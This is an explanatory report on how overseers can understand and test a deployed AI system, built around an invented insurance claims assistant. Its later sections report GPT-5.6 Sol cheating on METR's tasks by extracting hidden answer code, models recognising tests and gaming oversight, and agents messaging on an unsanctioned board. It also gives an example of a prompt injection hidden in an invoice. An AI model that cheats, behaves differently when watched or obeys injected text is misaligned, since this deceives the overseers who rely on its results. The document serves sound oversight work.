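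The first three links left the operator's attention as almost the only protection for someone crossing where this woman did. Because of the fourth, Uber did not know how good that protection was.

These links are easier to pick out after the crash than they would have been before. A map would have been useful for showing all of them to one person who had to decide whether the tests were safe. That person was not the operator, whose knowledge of the driving system the NTSB ruled out as a factor in the crash. Uber's engineers had designed most of the links, so they would have learned nothing new about their own parts from a map.

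When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. The software now kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and no longer paused before emergency braking. Uber also put a second person back in the car. Some of these changes may not have been responses to the crash, since the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned technical and operational changes before it.

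### When a list of components is enough

The Uber test car had a lidar unit (a laser sensor), eight radars, eleven cameras and Volvo's emergency braking. Two of its systems could brake for a pedestrian, but Uber had arranged for only one to be active at a time, which an inventory of the parts would not have shown.

An inventory is still the right tool for questions about single components. If the language model's supplier announces that it will withdraw the June release, the insurer can check the inventory to see whether it is affected and who has to act. An inventory is also enough for a simple system whose outputs always go to a person, such as a model that sorts incoming post into folders for clerks who read every letter.

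The insurer needs a control structure when a component can act without human approval, when two components can act on the same thing, or when one component or person is the backup for another. All three conditions apply to payments. The analysis takes more time and skill than making a list. Thomas (2024) warns in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. The insurer can limit the work by drawing control structures only for the harms on its list.

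### Why learned components are hard to separate

In ordinary software, a programmer can often replace one component with another that gives the same outputs and leave the rest alone. This is much less often possible with components that learn from data, even if a map shows them as separate boxes. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem *entanglement* in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything".

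Training sets a model's weights jointly. A fraud model might combine the size of a claim, the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims. If the insurer starts recording claim sizes differently and retrains the model, the weight on claim size will change, and the weights on the other two inputs may too. A customer whose details have not changed can then get a different score.

Entanglement also spreads between components. Suppose the intake classifier often labels lost luggage as a home claim, and the claims department adds a line to the system prompt telling the language model to treat any home claim that mentions a suitcase as a travel claim. The data team later releases a classifier that labels luggage correctly, but the line stays in the prompt, so the assistant now checks a suitcase stolen in a burglary against the customer's travel policy. The assistant's decisions on burglaries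 have become worse even though the classifier has improved.

The arrows on the map have not changed. The insurer can see from the map that a new classifier may affect the language model's decisions, and therefore which decisions to check again, but cannot use it to predict how they will change.

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI system must work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives GPT-6 Astra's best scores as 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

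The harnesses differ in what they carry forward from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

Those two best scores were also obtained at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The gap between the harnesses is still large at equal effort. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter; two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With the effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

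An earlier experiment helps explain why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support its finding.

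These games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. A harness would probably make less difference to a one-step task, such as labelling a claim as motor or home. But when a claim runs to forty letters, the insurer should expect the result to depend on which letters the harness keeps.

Readers can also easily miss a change of harness when they compare scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including an earlier one by TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The insurer could make a similar mistake if it chose a language model by a published score and then ran it in a harness with different settings. Its inventory should therefore list the harness as a component, along with the harness's version and memory settings.

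### Signs of a bad map

An overseer who receives a map that someone else has drawn can check it for several common faults:

- A component has no owner. If an employee who has since left wrote the script that removes duplicate claims, nobody will tell the overseer when it changes or stops working.
- Components share storage, but the map has no line between them. Anything that one component writes there can affect another that reads it. Shared storage can even connect parts that are meant to be isolated, as in July 2026, when, according to the evaluation organisation METR, supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.
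- A command has no feedback. The insurer's overseer can reverse a refusal, for example, but if no list of refusals reaches her, she will learn of a wrong one only when a customer complains.
- A person appears as a safeguard, with no note of what alerts them or how long they have to act. Uber's operator would have appeared this way on many diagrams.
- The harness, the system prompt and the model share a single box labelled "AI". The overseer then cannot tell which of them changed when the behaviour does.
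- The map shows only what happens when everything works. If the search index does not respond, the harness might stop the claim, try again, or send it to the language model with no policy passages at all. The overseer needs to know which, because in the last case the assistant will still write a decision.

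## Reading the documentation

The overseer next reads the documentation from the people who built the components. They may have measured how often each component is wrong and on which inputs, which the map does not show. They write different documents for different readers, and some never reach an overseer.

### The kinds of document

A *model card* is a short description of one model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format. A card covers the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its measured performance, preferably broken down by relevant groups and conditions. An overseer can learn from a card what the makers tested, but not how the model performs on her organisation's cases or with its system prompt, because the makers had neither.

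A *system card* is a report that some developers publish with a major release. It usually covers tests of the model and some of the safeguards around it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists what OpenAI evaluated for the system card of ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate websites. The list includes compliance with usage policies, attempts to bypass the safeguards, invented facts, fairness, cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An insurer should know about some of these, but would still not know how often the model misreads an exclusion in a home insurance policy.

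*Dataset documentation* records where data came from, who labelled it and what it leaves out. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) provides a common template. This documentation helps an overseer guess where a model will be weak. If all the claims used to train the invented insurer's intake classifier came through the website, she can expect more errors on claims that arrive by post, though she can't tell from the datasheet how many more.

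A *change log* lists what the supplier changed and when, so an overseer can check whether a component changed in the week that errors rose. But it contains only the changes that the supplier thought worth listing. For example, a supplier might save money by quantizing a language model, which means running it with less precise numbers, and keep the model's name. The outputs can then change slightly without an entry in the log.

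The remaining two documents are the *instructions for use*, written for the organisation that runs the system, and the *technical file*, written to show authorities that the system meets the rules. The European Union's AI Act specifies what both must contain for high-risk systems.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must contain:

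- the supplier's identity and the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested for and that users can expect, with any known circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people, the input data the system needs, and relevant facts about the training and test data;
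- where applicable, information that helps users interpret the output, and what the system can provide to help explain it;
- changes to the system that the supplier planned in advance;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how to collect and store its logs.

Article 11 requires the supplier to draw up the technical file before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. The supplier must describe how it developed the system, including any pre-trained models from other companies, and state its main design choices and the assumptions behind them. The file must also describe the training data and test methods, include dated and signed test reports, and assess the oversight measures the system needs. Other parts cover the system's limits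 and foreseeable unintended outcomes, the reasons for the choice of performance metrics, risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Annex IV also requires a description of the architecture that explains how software components "build on or feed into each other". This is close to the description an overseer needs, but the supplier keeps the technical file for the authorities, and the Act does not give the customer a general right to see it. An organisation that wants its overseer to read the architecture description should require access to it in the purchase contract.

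These duties do not yet apply because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the date for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems in products already covered by EU safety law moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, so some overseers may wait longer for these documents.

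The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards are supposed to give suppliers technical ways to meet the Act's requirements. Without them, suppliers have to decide largely for themselves how much detail makes instructions "complete", and two suppliers of similar systems may decide very differently.

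The invented claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the settlement of motor, home or travel claims. The insurer can still use Article 13 as a checklist when it buys components. Since August 2025, Article 53 has also required suppliers of general-purpose models, including the insurer's supplier, to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Some open-source models are exempt.

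### How much suppliers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

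The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models, and the effects of that use. They published many evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. An overseer therefore can't rule out that a model did well on a published test because it was trained on the answers.

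The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 comes from the index itself, because the researchers made several indicators stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee much documentation either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release weights, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

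The AI Agent Index comes closer to what an overseer needs because it covers whole products. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025 and looked for public information on 45 points about each, without testing the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the companies behind only four of the 30 agents made substantive comments.

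Across all topics, the researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common in the eight of the 45 points that concern safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of the 240 entries were empty. The share of these entries that were empty was 44% for chat products and 66% for enterprise platforms, the kind of product an insurer would be likely to buy. Only four agents had a system card about the agent and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine had published results on capability benchmarks. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had found a similar imbalance, with ample information about what agents could do and little about safety.

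Both indices count only public disclosures. A large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement, so an empty entry is a reason to ask for the information. A high score also does not mean that the documents are useful to an overseer. IBM could gain a point by publishing the energy consumption of its training run, but this would not help anyone recognise a wrong output.

### A procedure for reading

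The overseer begins by matching every component on the map to a document. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) likewise puts a profile of the application's function, intended context and structure before assessing any risk. At the invented insurer, the language model comes with a system card and a change log, the data team has written a model card for the intake classifier, and the payment tool has a manual. Nobody has documented the search index, the system prompt or the harness. The insurer built all three itself, so it is responsible for these gaps.

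She then marks each claim in the documents as *measured* if it comes with a figure and an account of the test that produced it, or *asserted* if it has no evidence attached. An asserted claim may well be true. Documents rarely list the topics they leave out, so to find what is *missing* she needs her own list of questions, based on the harms the system could cause.

For every measured claim, she writes down the conditions of the test: the version of the component, the date, the data, the prompt and harness, and who carried it out. Suppose the classifier's model card gives its accuracy as 96%. The data team tested it on last winter's claims, of which 70% were motor, 25% home and 5% travel. It labelled 98% of the motor claims correctly, 97% of the home claims and only 60% of the travel claims:

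0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.96

In July, travel claims rise to 20% of the total, while motor falls to 60% and home to 20%. The same classifier now has an accuracy of about 90%:

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.60 ≈ 0.90

At 500 claims a day, the number of wrong labels rises from about 21 to 49. The 96% figure on the card was correct, and the classifier has not changed. An overseer who knew only that figure would probably look for a fault in the software.

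Finally, she turns each gap into a question for the supplier or a test of her own. Part of her notes might look like this:

| Claim or topic | Mark | Conditions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels 96% of claims correctly | Measured | Version 2.3; last winter's claims; the data team's own test | Ask for the figures by type of claim |
| The language model keeps to the passages it receives | Asserted | None given | Test it with an unusual policy term that contradicts common practice |
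| The search index holds every policy in force | Asserted | None given | Search for ten policies issued this week |
| What the assistant does when the index returns nothing | Missing | – | Test it on a copy of the system |
| How much notice the supplier gives before withdrawing a model | Missing | – | Ask the supplier |

Asking the supplier is better when only the supplier can know the answer, as with training data or plans to withdraw the component. When the answer depends on the insurer's own claims, policies or settings, a test is better because the supplier would be guessing. If the supplier does not answer and no test is possible, the insurer should treat the point as unknown and decide whether it can still use the component where that point matters. It should also keep a dated copy of every document, since suppliers can edit web pages without notice.

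### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported in its own documents that the model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

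In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients to find one who had it.

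The study covered a single hospital and used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, so its result does not show that Epic's figures were false. Epic also objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But a hospital that read only Epic's figures would have had little warning of the gap between them and the study's result.

In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and started advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Kamran and colleagues returned to the Michigan hospital's data in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) and found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when its predictions were made. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for only those made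 before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it much less useful as an early warning.

Epic's AUC would have counted as measured under the reading procedure. The useful questions would have been about the conditions of that measurement: which hospitals the data came from, what counted as sepsis, and whether the scores dated from before or after treatment began. A clinician overseeing the model could have asked these questions without knowing how it calculates a score.

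### Whether documentation helps its readers

There is little controlled evidence on this. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Boyd gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. The eleven who also received a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the twelve who did not. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and its participants were engineers choosing how to use data, not overseers judging the outputs of a finished system.

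Liang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger intervention in *What's documented in AI?*, writing detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. They found a moderate association between the new cards and more downloads. People may therefore prefer well-documented models, but downloads do not measure whether anyone understood a model better or used it more safely. Neither study tested whether people who have read the documents can predict the system's failures better than people who haven't, which is the most important question here.

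It would be unwise to assume that overseers read and understand the documentation. Readers skip long documents, and an overseer without technical training may not know that a system with an AUC of 0.8 can still raise many false alarms. Since the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, employers no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, only to take measures to support it.

### Outdated documents and missing interactions

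A document describes a component as it was at the time of writing. If the supplier updates the insurer's language model in October, a system card from June describes a model that the insurer no longer uses. The card may still be roughly right, but the overseer can't tell which parts still apply.

Good maintenance solves most of this problem. If every document carries a version number, and the insurer refuses to install a component until the matching document arrives, the overseer at least knows that she is reading about the system she has. Article 11 likewise requires suppliers to keep the technical file up to date.

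Most documents also describe only one component at a time, and maintenance does much less to fix this weakness. Suppose the classifier's card states that it labels unclear claims as home claims, and the language model's card states that the model bases its answers on the passages it receives. A customer loses a camera abroad and describes the loss vaguely. The classifier labels the claim as home, the search index fetches the home policy, and the language model refuses the claim because that policy does not cover losses abroad, even though the customer's travel policy would have paid. Both cards are accurate and current, but neither describes this failure.

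A supplier that makes the whole system could describe such interactions, and Annex IV would require it to describe how the components fit together, but often there is no such supplier. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which companies assemble their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model, so neither could write a full account of the finished agent. In the invented example, only the insurer has both cards, the system prompt and the policies. Its overseer could have predicted the refused camera claim by reading the two cards together with the map, but she would have to run some vague travel claims through the assistant to learn how often this happens.

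## Testing how the system responds to changed conditions

The overseer gains dynamic understanding through tests like this before the system goes into use. She changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and sees what happens. She works on a copy of the system that has no connection to the bank.

Suppose she takes a motor claim that the assistant approves and translates it from German into Portuguese. If the assistant refuses the translation, the language may be the reason. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, so she has to send both versions several times. If the assistant approves the German version in all 10 runs and the Portuguese version in 4, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it approves the German version in only 6, she can't conclude much about Portuguese, but she has learned that the assistant is unreliable on this claim in both languages.

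### Six classes of change

| What changes | Method | Example at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Vary one factor, then combinations of factors; send related inputs and compare the outputs | The customer photographs an invoice instead of sending a typed one |
| Context, meaning the other text the model receives | Replace one piece of it | The search index returns passages from another customer's policy |
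| Users | Have different people make the same request | A lawyer, a teenager and someone with little German report the same burglary |
| Load | Replay recorded claims at several times the normal rate | A storm brings 3,000 claims in a day |
| Failure of a component | Break the component on purpose | The search index returns nothing |
| Hostile input | Have testers attack the system | An invoice contains hidden text telling the model to approve it |

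A load test should include the people who review payments, because the computers may cope with a storm while hundreds of customers wait for the overseer. If the 3,000 storm claims resemble ordinary ones, the payment rule will hold 360 payments for review instead of 60. Checking them takes 1,440 minutes, and the overseer has 420.

Hostile input is different because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in tests. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. An attacker who sent 1,000 doctored invoices, each with an independent 0.21% chance of success, would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. For a related kind of attack, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.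 In another test, OpenAI took half the attacks from a program it had not used in training, since a model might resist only the attacks it was trained on.

### Combinations of conditions

A tester who varies one factor at a time will miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. The assistant might handle letters in Portuguese and photographed invoices but misread a photograph of a Portuguese invoice. Testing every combination is rarely practical. With five factors and four values for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and checking the results at 4 minutes each would take the overseer about 68 hours.

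*Pairwise testing* covers every pair of values instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the general formula: *n* conditions with *v* values each have vᵗ × C(n, t) combinations of *t* values, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* conditions out of *n*. For pairs, that is 4² × 10 = 160. One test covers ten pairs, so the insurer needs at least 16 tests. These 16 are enough:

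| Test | Type of claim | Language | Papers | Amount (euros) | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motor | German | Typed | 200 | Normal |
| 2 | Motor | English | Handwritten | 1,900 | Slow |
| 3 | Motor | Polish | Photographed | 2,100 | Out of date |
| 4 | Motor | Portuguese | Missing | 20,000 | Empty |
| 5 | Home | German | Missing | 1,900 | Out of date |
| 6 | Home | English | Photographed | 200 | Empty |
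| 7 | Home | Polish | Handwritten | 20,000 | Normal |
| 8 | Home | Portuguese | Typed | 2,100 | Slow |
| 9 | Travel | German | Handwritten | 2,100 | Empty |
| 10 | Travel | English | Typed | 20,000 | Out of date |
| 11 | Travel | Polish | Missing | 200 | Slow |
| 12 | Travel | Portuguese | Photographed | 1,900 | Normal |
| 13 | Unclear | German | Photographed | 20,000 | Slow |
| 14 | Unclear | English | Missing | 2,100 | Normal |
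| 15 | Unclear | Polish | Typed | 1,900 | Empty |
| 16 | Unclear | Portuguese | Handwritten | 200 | Out of date |

In any two columns, every pair of values appears exactly once. For example, Portuguese and photographed papers appear together in test 12. If that test fails, the overseer can change one condition at a time, perhaps by sending the same claim in German, until she knows which ones contribute to the failure.

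Testers have to reduce a continuous quantity to a few values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out, and their choice affects what the tests can find. The amounts of 1,900 and 2,100 euros lie just either side of the payment rule's limit. If the insurer tested 500 and 5,000 instead, it would not notice that someone had set the limit to 2,500 by mistake.

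The method relies on most failures being caused by only a few conditions at once. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two conditions caused most software failures. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value triggered about 40% of the failures, a pair triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Pairwise tests would therefore have missed about 30% of that server's failures. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but does not promise that this will find every defect. The 16 tests above cover only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values.

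The case is weaker for learned components. *TestifAI* (2026) says the method assumes that simple combinations dominate. It also notes that earlier uses of the method on deep learning aimed to make tests diverse, not to predict how combinations affect a model's behaviour. A language model's answer may depend on the wording of a whole letter, which no column in the table captures. An overseer who has seen the assistant pass all 16 tests may still be unable to predict the result of a seventeenth. Random variation adds to the problem, since a combination that fails in 30% of runs will pass a single test 70% of the time. Running each test ten times reduces the chance of missing such a failure to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

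### Tests without a known right answer

To score a test, someone normally has to know the correct output, which software testers call the *oracle*. For a disputed flood claim, an expert might need a day to work it out. NIST's *Our Research Program* lists testing without an oracle as a research area. *Metamorphic testing* is one way to do it. The tester sends two or more related inputs whose outputs should stand in a known relation, and checks only the relation. For the claims assistant, some of these relations might be:

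- Changing the customer's name does not change the decision.
- Adding an irrelevant page, such as a restaurant menu, does not change it either.
- Moving the date of the loss to the day after the policy ended turns an approval into a refusal.
- Raising the amount never turns a held payment into an automatic one.

Suppose the overseer sends the system 200 old claims twice, changing only the name the second time, and the decision changes in 14 cases. To check whether this is bias, she sends the same 200 claims twice without changing anything, and the decision changes in 12. The names made little or no difference, but about 6% of these customers would get a different answer just by asking again.

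Metamorphic tests miss errors that affect both versions of an input equally. If the assistant wrongly refuses a flood claim under both names, the two answers match and the test passes.

### Breaking a part on purpose

In *fault injection*, the tester deliberately makes a component fail and watches what the others do. The map of the system records what must be true for each component to work, and the tester makes each of these conditions false in turn. For example, the language model must receive passages from the current policy, so she loads last year's policies into the copy's search index. She then checks the decisions and the overseer's screen, where everything may appear normal.

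Partial failures can do more damage than complete ones. If the tester switches off the payment tool, no money goes out and the fault looks harmless. If she instead lets the tool send the money and blocks only its confirmation, the harness treats the payment as failed and tries again, so the customer gets the money twice.

### Testing parts and testing the whole

Tests of single components are cheap to repeat, and when one fails, the tester knows where to look. But it's hard to work out from them how the assembled system will perform. Suppose the intake classifier is right for 96% of claims, the search index returns the right passages for 97% of correctly labelled claims, and the language model decides 95% of claims correctly when it has the right passages. If every earlier error led to a wrong decision, the assistant would be right in

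0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88

or 88% of cases, which means 58 wrong decisions a day among 500 claims. The true figure could be better, because the model may notice that it has a home policy and a lost suitcase in front of it and ask for help. It could also be worse if customers' letters are messier than the tidy text in the component tests. The insurer has to test the whole assistant to find out.

A component can also look worse alone than it does in the system. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get round the model's refusals, without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It notes that the results measure only one layer of protection. A model can look better in testing than in the customer's system when the supplier tests it in a better harness than the customer's.

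It makes sense to test the assembled system first, because that is what customers will use, and then test its components to trace any failures. Some failures are too rare to wait for. If the search index loses its connection only once a year, the tester has to disconnect it deliberately.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the insurer runs 300 randomly chosen claims from last year through the assistant, and every decision is correct. The assistant's failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with this result.

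Let *p* be the probability that the assistant decides a claim wrongly. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% confidence range is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and

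p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on the error rate after 300 tests without a failure. An assistant that got 1% of claims wrong would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At 500 claims a day, a 1% error rate would mean five wrong decisions a day, or about 1,800 a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the insurer would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. The rule gives an upper bound, so the assistant may well do better than 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic. An insurer that tested three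 components 300 times each and added the bounds would get 3%, even if all three components were nearly perfect.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent and to represent the claims the assistant will handle. Both conditions are easy to break. Testing 300 rewordings of ten claims is much closer to running ten tests than 300. The rule does not apply to the 16 pairwise tests, because the insurer chose them to be varied rather than representative.

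Even a representative sample may contain few cases of the kind that matters. If 5% of the sampled claims are travel claims, only 15 of the 300 tests concern travel. The exact formula then allows a failure rate of up to 18% for these claims. The insurer could estimate that rate more precisely with fewer extra tests if it sampled each type of claim separately instead of enlarging the whole sample.

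### Scores that mislead

A test score depends on what the scorer counts as success. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon changed enormously with the treatment of such attempts:

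| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three measurements as robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left it with no data for several informative long tasks. None of the ways of handling these attempts is clearly right, because a model that cheats at a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

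The insurer could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the test claims come from its archive and the file names still end in "refused" or "paid", the assistant may score well by reading them. An overseer can't tell this from the score, but she can notice it by reading some of the traces, the recorded steps the system took in each test.

The test itself may also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, with automatic tests that decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI published it in 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems for faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

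- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the solution. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, all of which had caused difficulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. Bad tests could lower a model's score, but OpenAI also found that memorization could raise it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some of the problems or their original solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training.

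OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. After a second audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete solutions passed.

The insurer scores the assistant against past decisions by claims handlers. If 5% of these were wrong, a perfect assistant would score 95%, and one that copied the handlers' mistakes would score higher. The insurer can have a second handler recheck the claims on which the assistant disagrees with the past decision. It should also recheck some on which they agree, since a wrong answer that matches a wrong decision is counted as correct.

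### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test results do not show how it will behave with customers. In a June 2026 system card, the AI developer Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant, and adds that the model does not always state this awareness. Anthropic found significantly higher rates of stated awareness in its Sonnet 5 model than in earlier models. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

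Measurements of a model's awareness that it is being tested are uncertain. Testers often search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, which misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. Different measures can also disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that stated awareness was higher in that model than in its recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic trusted the measure of stated awareness.

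A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore distinguishes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from *oversight gaming*, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

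METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that testers would also detect worse tendencies. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehaviour, because this takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

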